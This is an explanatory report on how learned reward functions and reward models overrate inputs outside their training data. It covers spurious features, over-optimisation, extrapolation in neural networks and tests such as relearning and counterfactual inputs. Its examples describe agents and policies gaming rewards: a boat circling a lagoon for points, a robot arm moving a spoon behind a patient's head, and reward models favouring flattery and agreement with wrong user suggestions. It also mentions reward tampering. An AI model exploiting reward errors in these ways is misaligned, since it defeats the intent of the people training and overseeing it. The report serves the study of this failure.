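# When learned reward functions give impossibly high scores: overestimated rewards outside the training data

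## Reward networks and the range of the true reward

A reward network is a neural network that predicts how good an outcome is. Engineers fit it to human judgements and then train a second system to seek outcomes that the network scores highly. They have used this method to train simulated robots to do backflips and language models to follow instructions. But a reward network can fit its training data closely and still give some other input a score that no real outcome could earn, such as 7 on a scale that ends at 1. Such a score shows that the network has not learned the reward its designers intended. This is also a practical problem, because training the second system for high scores can lead it to that input.

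### Why anyone learns a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The rule for picking actions is called the policy, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) applies this framework to language models. The text so far is the observation, the next token (a word or piece of a word) is the action, and the model is the policy. Only the reward has no ready counterpart, because the environment doesn't provide a score for how helpful an answer is.

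Writing a reward function by hand is difficult. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Someone would have to express "well scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings. If the formula is only rough, the robot may learn behaviour that satisfies it without doing the intended task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game in which the researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

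People usually know good behaviour when they see it, so an alternative is to have a person supply the reward, but training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for anyone to grade. Christiano and colleagues therefore had people judge only a small sample. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. A network learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained on the network's predictions while new comparisons kept coming in. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The comparisons covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and for the rest the network's predictions were the only reward.

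The *Reward Networks* documentation page for imitation, a Python library, shows a wrapper that replaces an environment's reward function with the network's output. For language models, the learned reward function is usually called a "reward model". Later work copied the set-up in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a model with six billion parameters learned from the rankings to assign a single number to any prompt and answer.

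### Two ways to train the network

The first way is regression on numerical labels. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, worked with 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Five crowd workers had rated each summary on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average rating served as the label. Write r(x) for the label of input x and r̂(x) for the network's prediction. Training then minimises the mean squared error over the N labelled examples:

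loss = (1/N) Σ (r(x) − r̂(x))²

Predicting 0.9 where the label is 0.1 costs 0.64; predicting 0.2 costs 0.01.

The second way needs only comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards and on nothing else:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r̂(A) − r̂(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The gap between the rewards that the network gives two answers is a prediction of the log odds that one answer is better than the other. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the training target this way. A gap of 0 means that the two answers are equally likely to be preferred, a gap of 2 means that the higher-scoring answer is preferred 88 per cent of the time, and a gap of 4 means 98 per cent. The loss on each comparison is −log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected)), which shrinks as the network scores the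 preferred answer further above the rejected one. To correct for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random, because people keep making mistakes however wide the gap is.

Comparisons became popular largely because people find them easier to give than scores. The evidence on which method is more accurate is mixed. Böhm and colleagues generally got better results from the comparison loss. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found the best version of each about equal, at 93.0 for comparisons and 92.7 for regression on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the two across many base models, using the same samples with both kinds of annotation, and found that regression performed much better. For the question of impossible scores, accuracy matters less than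 whether the labels come with a scale, and only regression labels do.

### What "above the true range" means

The true reward is the reward the designers intend the network to predict. Its true range is the interval of values it can take. An input is overrated when its predicted reward is far above its true reward. A score is out of range when it is above the true range.

These definitions are easy to apply to regression on 0/1 labels (1 for success, 0 for failure). No outcome is worth more than 1, so a score of 7 is impossibly high and overrates any input by at least 6. The networks that Böhm and colleagues trained could still return such a score, because their linear output layer could produce any number and the loss depended only on their outputs for the labelled examples.

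Most overestimates are not so obliging. Suppose the network gives 0.9 to a bad answer whose true reward is 0.1, and a correct 0.8 to a good one. A system that picks the higher score takes the bad answer and loses 0.7 of true reward. It would have lost exactly the same 0.7 had the bad answer scored 7. The difference is that 0.9 looks like an ordinary good score, and only a fresh human judgement of that particular answer would expose it. Out-of-range scores are the clearest sign of overrated inputs, and a count of them can miss most of the problem. (For the same reason, capping the output at 1 leaves a wrong score wrong.)

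Overestimation is harder to define when the reward model is trained on comparisons, because adding 10 to every score changes neither the predicted preferences nor the training loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". To say that a score is too high, one must first align the predicted and true scales, for instance by shifting both so that the starting policy's answers average zero.

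Suppose we have one prompt and three answers, A, B and C. The starting policy writes A and B about equally often, and writes C only about once in a thousand tries, too rarely to affect the average. The raters have compared A with B but have never seen C. On the aligned scale, the best possible answer has a true reward of 2.

| Answer | True reward | Network 1, raw | Network 2, raw | Either network, aligned |
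|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear and correct | 1 | 11 | −4 | 1 |
| B: vague | −1 | 9 | −6 | −1 |
| C: one stock phrase, repeated | −3 | 17 | 2 | 7 |

Both networks put A ahead of B by 2, so both correctly predict that raters choose A 88 per cent of the time, and their training losses are identical. Their raw scores are misleading. Network 1 seems to score A far too high, and Network 2 seems to give C a score that a very good answer might deserve. Subtracting each network's average over the starting policy's answers (10 and −5) gives the same scores for both. A and B are then exactly right, and C scores 7, which is 5 above the possible maximum and 10 above its true reward. The error on C also appears in the differences between scores, which the subtraction doesn't change. Both networks predict that raters would prefer C to A 99.8 per cent of the time, whereas raters would choose A 98 per cent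 of the time.

In practice, raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the free constant can differ from one prompt to the next. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) states that two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that equivalent rewards yield the same preferences and, in the usual training problem, the same best policy, so the constant does no harm to training, but it makes raw scores hard to interpret. In *Rufus-Air*, an openly documented training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one public reward model over three collections of human comparisons. The preferred answers averaged 17.06 in the first collection, 9.60 in the second and −4.23 in the third. Even the rejected answers in the first averaged 12.08. They warn against ranking the collections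 by these numbers, and a raw score of 17 from such a model is not evidence that the score is impossibly high.

A common practice is to subtract the same constant from every reward. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that answers written by their labellers had an average reward of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the starting policy's average reward to zero, as in the table. A single shift aligns the scales on average, but they can still differ on individual prompts.

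The other complication is the size of the unit. The Bradley-Terry model can determine it, since doubling every gap between scores changes the predicted percentages, but only if the labels record how often raters disagree. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large reward model stood in for the human raters and always marked the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. Training on such labels favors ever larger gaps between scores, so long as the order is right. Gao and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the scores against a set of labels that gave probabilities instead of a single preferred answer. Without a correction like this, a score can exceed the true range merely because the network's unit is too small.

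### Moving away from the starting policy

Answer C does no damage while the policy almost never writes it. How far a policy has moved from its starting point is therefore something to measure, and the standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a starting policy π₀ it is the sum, over all possible answers y, of

π(y) × ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

and its unit is the nat. If the starting policy gives each of two answers half the time, and the new one gives them 90 and 10 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. A policy that has come to write C every time, when it began by writing it once in a thousand, has moved ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

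Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for this drift from the reward during training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the KL divergence to measure how hard a policy has been optimised. This measure is slightly unreliable. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than other methods for the same improvement, so two policies with equal divergence may not have been optimised equally hard against the reward model.

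Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, without training the policy further. When no two answers tie, the KL divergence from the starting policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n. That gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n they tried.

Best-of-n also shows how selection can pick out an overrated input. Four draws include answer C about 0.4 per cent of the time, while a thousand draws include it 63 per cent of the time. Whenever C is drawn, it wins with a score of 7 against 1. Searching harder raises the predicted reward but, past some point, can lower the true reward. This stage is called over-optimisation.

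### An early warning, and learned rewards in 2026

In the boat race, the game computed its score correctly, but people had chosen the wrong thing to reward. In the same December 2016 post, OpenAI considered learned rewards as a remedy and identified a different fault in them. One proposal was to infer a "common sense" reward for a new game from many similar games. OpenAI warned that if neural networks inferred the reward, adversarial examples (inputs that make a network go badly wrong) could give the reward function "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable real-world goal. Answer C is a small example of such a region.

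There are now alternatives to learned reward models. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks or rubrics is "now a standard stage" in training language models, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). An automatic check runs the code or compares the final answer with a known one. A rubric lists criteria for a particular task, a language model judges each one, and the results combine into a single reward, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Some developers have dropped the older kind of reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using only automatic checks, so that a reward model's noise cannot dominate training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the network that outputs only a number with a language model that reasons before judging by a rubric.

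Some rewards are still learned. The judge in DeepSeek-V4 is trained by reinforcement learning with a small amount of human annotation, and the judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) learned from human preference data. Plain reward models are also still in use. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) studies training runs that use a checker for mathematics and a learned reward model for chat. Chang and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry reward model for open-ended answers that no program can check, and put it in the last of eight training stages so that the policy would have less time to exploit it. Training with it raised the model's win rate in creative writing from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent. They did not use it on prompts with complicated instructions, because its scores on those were unreliable.

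## Fitting the training data without learning the intended reward

Two functions that agree on every training example have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. A learned reward function may therefore fit the data as well as the intended reward does while depending on a spurious feature, something that accompanies high reward in the training data but is not the reason for it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a network that learns about driving from a human driver. The brake light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network may learn to reward braking when the light is on, although the light was not why the driver braked. Held-out examples from the same source won't expose the mistake, because the light and the braking go together there too.

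### A gridworld network that learned the wrong rule

Michaud and colleagues trained a reward network on a simple game. The world was an 11 by 11 greyscale image containing an agent and a goal block placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent reached and covered the goal, and 0 otherwise. The network received the images from before and after each move. The researchers trained it by regression on the true reward, using moves by an expert policy, so the labels contained no human error. On moves from this game, the network's output closely matched the true reward.

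They then made a saliency map, which shows how strongly the predicted reward responds to a small change in each pixel (the derivative of the predicted reward with respect to that pixel). The prediction depended almost entirely on the "after" image. The game's own code, by contrast, finds the goal in the "before" image, because an agent standing on the goal hides it, and then checks whether the agent covers that spot in the "after" image. The network had to be using a different rule, and Michaud and colleagues guessed that it output 0 if a goal was visible anywhere in the "after" image and 1 otherwise.

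This rule never fails in the training game, because there is always exactly one goal and only the agent can hide it. The two rules can be told apart only in scenes that never occur in the game, so Michaud and colleagues made three by hand. This method is known as testing with counterfactual inputs.

| Scene after the move | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, agent elsewhere (as in training) | 0 | about 0 |
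| One goal, agent on it (as in training) | 1 | about 1 |
| No goal anywhere | 0 | about 1 |
| Two goals, agent on one of them | 1 | about 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | a large negative number |

The last row shows that the guess was not quite right either. A rule that outputs only 0 or 1 can't produce a large negative number, so visible goals must subtract from the score, and many goals subtract a lot. The amount per goal isn't fixed, since the output was only slightly below zero with two goals in view and the agent on neither. In training, the number of visible goals was always 0 or 1, so the labels determined the output only for those two cases.

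True rewards in this game range from 0 to 1. The learned reward function overrates the scene with no goal, giving it 1 instead of 0, but a score of 1 looks ordinary. With many goals, the function, which is wrong, extrapolates to a score below the range rather than an impossibly high one.

### The same mistake in the upward direction

A learned reward function can fit all its training data and still give impossibly high scores on other inputs. Suppose a robot should put a coin on a tray. The true reward is 1 if the tray holds at least one coin and 0 if it is empty, and every training picture shows either an empty tray or a tray with one coin. A network that has learned to add 1 for each visible coin fits every label exactly. But it gives a tray with ten coins a score of 10, although the true reward is 1. It also gives a score of 10 to an empty tray in front of a poster of ten coins, although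 the true reward is 0.

A network that underestimates the reward could fit the labels just as well as this one. If n is the number of visible coins, the formula n(2 − n) also gives 0 for no coins and 1 for one coin, but it gives −80 for ten. Whether a real network overestimates or underestimates the reward depends on its architecture and training.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found overestimated rewards in simulated robot tasks. They trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three tasks, with labels based on a known true reward. The networks picked the better of two unseen examples 93 to 98 per cent of the time. In one task, a robot arm had to feed a patient with a spoon. Nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so the network could use the signed distance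 between spoon and mouth in place of the actual distance. Signed distance is negative behind the patient's head, so the network scored a spoon there above one at the mouth.

A policy trained on this network moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. Its average predicted reward was 277, compared with 124 for a policy trained on the true reward. Its average true reward was −27, compared with 129 for the other policy. The network therefore ranked the two policies in the wrong order, though 277 is not too high in itself, because the network learned from comparisons.

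In another task, the arm had to reach a target, but the policy folded the arm and spun it. A saliency map showed that the predicted reward rose with the speed of one joint, which is not part of the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed such irrelevant inputs from the data, the policy improved drastically. Test accuracy was a poor predictor of these failures, and some networks with over 99 per cent accuracy still produced bad policies.

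### When a wrong reward still gives good behaviour

Michaud and colleagues also trained policies on their faulty gridworld network. These policies earned almost exactly as much true reward as policies trained on the true reward, both in the original game and in a new version with goals in both corners. In the new version, the network's scores were wrong nearly everywhere. It gave about 0 on a goal, where the true reward is 1, and slightly negative scores elsewhere, where the true reward is 0. But the goals still scored highest, which was enough to lead the policy to them.

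The results in Atari games were less reassuring. The networks took the latest four frames of the game as input and predicted whether the player had just scored. The researchers blurred one patch of the screen at a time and recorded how much the output changed. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the output depended mostly on the position of the ball. In the submarine game Seaquest, it depended mostly on the score display. Seaquest updates the display at the moment it gives the reward, so a network can predict the reward from a change in those pixels without recognizing the digits or learning anything else about the game. Breakout updates its display one step too late for a network to predict the reward this way.

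The table compares policies trained on these networks with policies trained on the true reward. The comparisons without the display use the same networks, which were trained with the display present.

| Game | Points, trained on the true reward | Points, trained on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
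| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |

All four policies trained on a network did much worse. But the Seaquest network, which relied on the display, did no worse in relative terms than the Breakout network, which followed the ball. It did relatively better once the display was gone, even though its output had become very noisy. The saliency maps correctly identified what each output depended on, but they were poor predictors of how well a policy would do.

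One reason is that quite different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, or potential, to each state. Potential shaping replaces the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Along a path from s₀ to s_T, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has potential zero, what remains is −Φ(s₀). That depends only on where the agent started, which it can't change, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

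Suppose one room has potential 50, all other states have potential 0, and γ is 1. Entering the room adds 50 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 50. If the true reward ranges from 0 to 1, the score for entering is impossibly high, but it does no harm as long as the agent must leave before the episode ends. An out-of-range score means that the network has not learned the intended reward, but a policy trained on the network may still behave well.

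*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that two reward functions give every possible path the same total reward, up to a constant factor, if and only if their only differences are that factor, potential shaping with zero potential at the starting states, and any changes to the rewards for moves the agent can never reach.

The gridworld network's error did no harm in the original game because no move could remove the goal from view without putting the agent on top of it, so the agent could never get the false score of 1 for an empty world. Michaud and colleagues imagined adding an object that deletes every goal when the agent touches it. The network would then reward the agent for going to that object, while the true reward would be 0. The learned function would be the same, but the agent could now reach the state where the network's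 error is largest. Evaluating a policy in the original game could not have revealed this problem.

### Spurious features in reward models for language

A language model can write any text, so there is always some chance, however small, that it will write an answer the reward model overrates. Researchers have found many spurious features in reward models. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examines a seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on human comparisons published by Anthropic. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's internal activity as a combination of a few components, called features, out of many thousands. People can often recognise what a feature responds to. Deleting a feature and rescoring the text shows how much that feature contributes to the reward.

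Some features responded to mere politeness. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and so did telling the user "You're right. I'm wrong." Web addresses lowered the score so much that an answer with made-up ones scored lower than an answer with an irrelevant fact about Paris. Deleting the features removed only part of these effects.

One reader of the post counted the training comparisons in which only one of the two answers contained "https://". Raters rejected that answer 940 times and preferred it 199 times. A rule that penalises web addresses is therefore right in 83 per cent of those comparisons, whatever the raters actually disliked. The same reader suggested that the odd test answers may show only that the model fails on unfamiliar text, and that it may judge ordinary answers more sensibly. That is plausible, but failure on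 unfamiliar text is the problem this report describes. The post's author also considered this a weak model and expected a commercial one to do better.

Stronger models have similar problems. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to prevent this, scored correct answers lower for being long, sometimes lower than short wrong ones. Fein and colleagues also added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions for which a model had scored the right answer highest. The models then favoured the suggested answer 24 to 63 per cent of the time.

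Removing a single direction from the model's internal activity reduced the biases for length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position. It didn't work for agreement with the user, probably because users are often right, so agreement is also a useful cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains that when a model relies on several correlated spurious features, suppressing one can shift optimisation pressure to the others.

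Formatting seems easier to isolate. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, generated 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one with Markdown formatting (such as headings and bold type) and one without. They used the pairs to find ten features that respond to formatting. Suppressing these features in six reward models raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the hardest part of the RM-Bench test, where style is misleading.

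In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that labels don't determine the learned reward function. They trained reward models from the Llama and Gemma families of language models on the same comparisons with the same settings. When scoring answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, models built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The difference came from the starting language models.

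Reward models learn some of what their designers intend. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports features for ethical considerations and structured analysis, both of which accompany answers that people prefer.

### Testing an explanation of a score

Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps to form a guess, then edited images to test it. Recent work suggests that the testing is essential. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) split the scores of two reward models into contributions from 64 internal components, then replaced each component's activity and measured how much the score changed. The components with the largest contributions were not the ones whose replacement changed the score most. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, though each average rests on only three pairs of answers.

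*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of reward model scores. A language model proposed features, such as a habit of phrasing, that might explain why one answer had scored higher than another. The researchers then added the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if the first answer's score rose and the second's fell. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35 to 38 per cent of the time across three reward models, and those from explainers trained on the results of such tests passed 38 to 48 per cent of the time. Some explanations may have failed because the rewriting was clumsy, but a plausible explanation of a reward model's score is still more likely to fail this test than to pass it.

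For agents that act over many steps, *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) compares two paths from the same state and their average rewards. The agent could take either path, which makes the comparison easier to interpret. But the method would have missed the fault in the gridworld, which appeared only in scenes that no path could reach. Finding such scenes by hand requires a good guess about where to look, though automated search can help.

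### Telling this fault from similar ones

In the gridworld, the network learned the wrong function even though its training labels were accurate. Other faults can cause equally bad behaviour but need different remedies.

When a reward is badly written, like the points in OpenAI's boat race, people can find the mistake by reading the formula. The rule "no goal visible means 1" was learned rather than written, so discovering it took saliency maps and edited images.

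Mistaken human labels put the error into the training data. If raters prefer confident wrong answers, a network that predicts their choices perfectly has learned their mistake, and more careful rating would help. In the gridworld, every label was correct, and more labels from the same game would have changed nothing because the network needed different scenes. The two faults often occur together, and Tien and colleagues found that noise in the labels can make a network more likely to learn the wrong reward.

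A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is called goal misgeneralisation. If the goal block were always in the top left corner during training, a policy trained on the true reward might learn to go to that corner, and would keep going there after the block had moved. Comparing the learned reward's scores for the bad policy and a good one shows which fault is present. In all three robot tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy higher, which a correct reward would not have done, so the reward was at fault.

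Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward, for instance by overwriting the stored number. An agent that deletes the goals in the gridworld is not tampering, because the reward network still receives accurate observations and computes its usual function. Protecting the computer it runs on would therefore not help. The Seaquest case is less clear. An agent that could repaint the score display would be tampering with the network's input, but this would work only because the network had learned to rely on the display.

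## Why scores rise above the true range away from the data

The coin-counting network gives a tray of ten coins a score of 10 because it has learned a wrong rule, and anyone who knew the rule could predict the score. Some other impossible scores don't follow from any rule. Training fits only the labelled examples, so the output for a very different input is whatever the weights happen to produce, which is sometimes very high.

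### A room the data left out

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, built a small world where this happens, a closed 20-by-20 grid divided in half by a wall with a gap two cells wide. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room, and the true reward of a cell ranges from −1 to 10. The researchers trained a reward network on 2,500 comparisons between 30-step stretches of behaviour. They generated the preference in each comparison from the true reward with the Bradley-Terry model, so human misjudgement played no part.

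The behaviour being compared came from a policy, called the sampler, that trained on the learned reward while comparisons were still coming in, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues. The sampler typically kept to the inner room, so the comparisons often included too little data about the outer room, and the network produced spurious high rewards there. McKinney and colleagues call these "reward delusions". The dangerous delusions score higher than anything in the training data. The learned scores have their own scale, but the sampler had spent most of its time where the true reward is highest, so a cell that scores higher than everything it visited is in effect above the true range.

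This happens partly because the network received the agent's position as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the current cell. Each cell therefore has its own weights in the first layer, and these affect the loss only when the cell appears in a comparison. If the agent never enters a cell, the loss does nothing to move that cell's weights from their random starting values. The later layers, which were fitted to other cells, turn those random values into a score. The outer room has nearly 200 cells, so a few are likely to get high scores by chance, even though nothing specifically pushes their scores upwards.

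McKinney and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five networks. They trained each one on its own resample of the comparisons, put the outputs on a common scale and used the average as the reward. Over 20 runs, the highest learned reward in any cell tended to be lower for the ensemble than for a single network, because averaging makes the errors smaller. If the scores of 200 unvisited cells were independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest would be about 2.7 on average, and averaging five such networks would lower it to about 1.2. The average still contains no more information about the outer room than a single network does.

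### Training a new policy on the finished reward

The delusions did the sampler little harm because it rarely reached the states where they occurred. To expose them, McKinney and colleagues used a relearning test, which Ibarz and colleagues had tried on Atari games in 2018. They froze the reward network, trained a new, randomly initialized policy on it, and measured how much true reward that policy earned. If the new policy does much worse than the sampler, the learned reward does not explain the sampler's performance.

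With a single network, some new policies in the two-room world did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse and earned close to nothing. With the ensemble, every new policy did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with either reward, so evaluating only the samplers would have shown no difference between the two rewards.

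McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method's learned reward works only for the policy trained alongside it, the method is a way of learning policies rather than rewards, and the reward is a temporary aid. That may be enough for someone who needs one policy in one environment, but not for someone who wants to reuse the reward later with a better training algorithm or a larger policy.

Their other main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forwards, minus a penalty for large movements. The researchers kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied the training budget from one million to eight million steps. This budget is the total number of steps the sampler could train for while the reward was being learned. For each budget, the researchers learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

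When the samplers practised for longer, they improved, but new policies trained on the learned reward got worse. The likely reason is the difference in data. After eight million steps of practice, nearly all the behaviour in the comparisons was good running, whereas the one-million-step data ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the network overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to a new policy, which starts by flailing about. In a simpler 10 by 10 grid, more practice eventually moved the learned reward further from the true one by a standard measure of distance between reward functions, but new policies trained on it did no worse.

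The same failure occurs in inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain an expert's demonstrated behaviour. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) found that rewards from standard deep-learning versions consistently failed to train good policies from scratch, even in the environment where the expert was recorded. Classical versions train a policy to completion each time they update the reward, which serves as something like a relearning test. Newer versions save time by improving the policy only slightly between updates, so they lack this check. Sapora and colleagues got better results by combining an ensemble of reward networks with random policy resets and a more stable loss.

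A failed relearning test doesn't prove that the learned reward scores anything too highly, because a new policy can also fail by getting stuck. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad output with a mediocre score can keep a policy near it and slow its progress, even though the best output scores higher. This can't explain the failure in the two-room world, because McKinney and colleagues computed the best policy under the learned reward directly, with a little randomness allowed, instead of training one step by step. When that policy earned nothing, the cause was therefore the reward itself. In HalfCheetah they trained the new policies in the usual way, so the failures could come from impossibly high scores, a reward that guided training poorly, or both.

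### Straight lines outside the data

Speeds, distances and quantities can go well beyond the values seen in training, and when they do, the network's architecture matters a great deal. In the two-room world, by contrast, no cell is further from the data than another.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces joined at bends. Training places the bends where they help fit the labels. Another bend beyond the last example would not improve the fit, so the last straight piece tends to continue.

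Suppose a robot pours water into a glass, and the true reward is the fraction of the glass that is full. In every training example, the robot pours between zero and one glassful. A single ReLU unit that outputs the number of glassfuls poured fits every label. For seven glassfuls, it gives a score of 7, although the highest possible reward is 1 and most of the water has spilled.

Now add examples of up to two glassfuls, and let the true reward fall steadily from 1 back to 0 as the spill grows. Two units fit these labels exactly:

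r̂(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)

For seven glassfuls this network gives 7 − 12 = −5, which is still wrong, but a policy trained on it would not learn to pour far too much. Whether a straight line leads to an impossibly high score depends on its slope at the edge of the data. If the examples stop while the reward is still rising, the score keeps rising beyond them. Including examples of pouring too much in the training data can make the line slope downwards.

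Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by gradient descent on squared error. (The proof assumes an infinitely wide layer and infinitely small training steps.) Start from the origin and move a distance t in any direction v. As t grows, a further step of length h changes the output by

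r̂((t + h)v) − r̂(tv) → β_v h

where the slope β_v depends on the direction and the training data but no longer on t. The difference from a straight line shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, the outputs became nearly linear almost immediately outside the data. Straight lines fitted to them had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Such networks therefore can't extrapolate a reward that levels off or turns down beyond the data, unless it follows straight lines from the origin. Xu and colleagues found that they failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions correctly when the training examples lay in every direction from the origin, but made much larger errors when one input was constant in training or some inputs were always positive. Spurious features leave similar gaps in the training data,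 because certain combinations of inputs never occur.

Layer normalisation, a common network component, prevents scores from growing without limit by rescaling a layer's activity to a standard size, whatever the size of the input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that very wide networks without it can learn functions whose average output over random starting weights is unbounded. It also proves that a single such layer anywhere in the network keeps this average below a finite bound for any training set and any input. In the paper's small experiments, the outputs of networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of networks with it soon levelled off.

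The bound is a worst case and need not match the true range. A network whose scores level off at 7 satisfies the theorem even if the true scale ends at 1. The guarantee also depends on how the network is trained. Ziomek and colleagues show that, even with normalisation, some weights fit the training data perfectly but give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. Gradient descent from a random start avoids those weights, at least in the very wide networks the proof covers. Language models contain normalisation layers throughout, so the scores of a reward model built on one won't follow a straight line indefinitely, but they can still go far above those of any good answer.

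### Drifting back to a constant

There is good evidence that unfamiliar inputs often have the opposite effect. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on inputs increasingly different from the training data. The outputs became more alike and moved towards the best constant prediction, which is the output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For squared error, this is the average label.

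In one of their tasks, an agent saw a picture and predicted the reward for naming each of ten classes and for abstaining. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. Each class was correct for a tenth of the pictures, so the best constant prediction was 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining. As the researchers added noise to the pictures, the predicted rewards moved towards these values. The agent chose the action with the highest predicted reward, so it abstained more and more often, even though it had not been trained to recognise strange pictures.

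Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the size of the signal inside the network. Training tunes each layer's weights to the patterns the training data produce. An unfamiliar picture matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the trained networks, these added up to roughly the best constant prediction.

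This is compatible with the straight lines, because the two results concern different kinds of distance from the data. Xu and colleagues scale an input up, which also scales up the signal inside the network. Kang and colleagues mostly blur, rotate or restyle their inputs, or add noise, and their theoretical analysis limits the inputs to a fixed maximum size. A reward network that takes in a robot's speeds and positions can receive numbers far larger than any in training, so the straight lines are the greater concern there. For a network that takes in camera images or text, where the individual values stay within their usual limits, a drift towards a constant is more likely. The network in the two-room world fits neither description well, because its inputs are always the same size, yet it gave spurious high scores to places absent from its training data.

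If a reward network reverts to a constant away from its training data, it can still overrate inputs, but its scores stay within the true range. Suppose half the training examples are successes labelled 1 and half are failures labelled 0. An unfamiliar failure then scores about 0.5, which is 0.5 too high but still between 0 and 1. A policy that already succeeds most of the time gains nothing by seeking out such failures.

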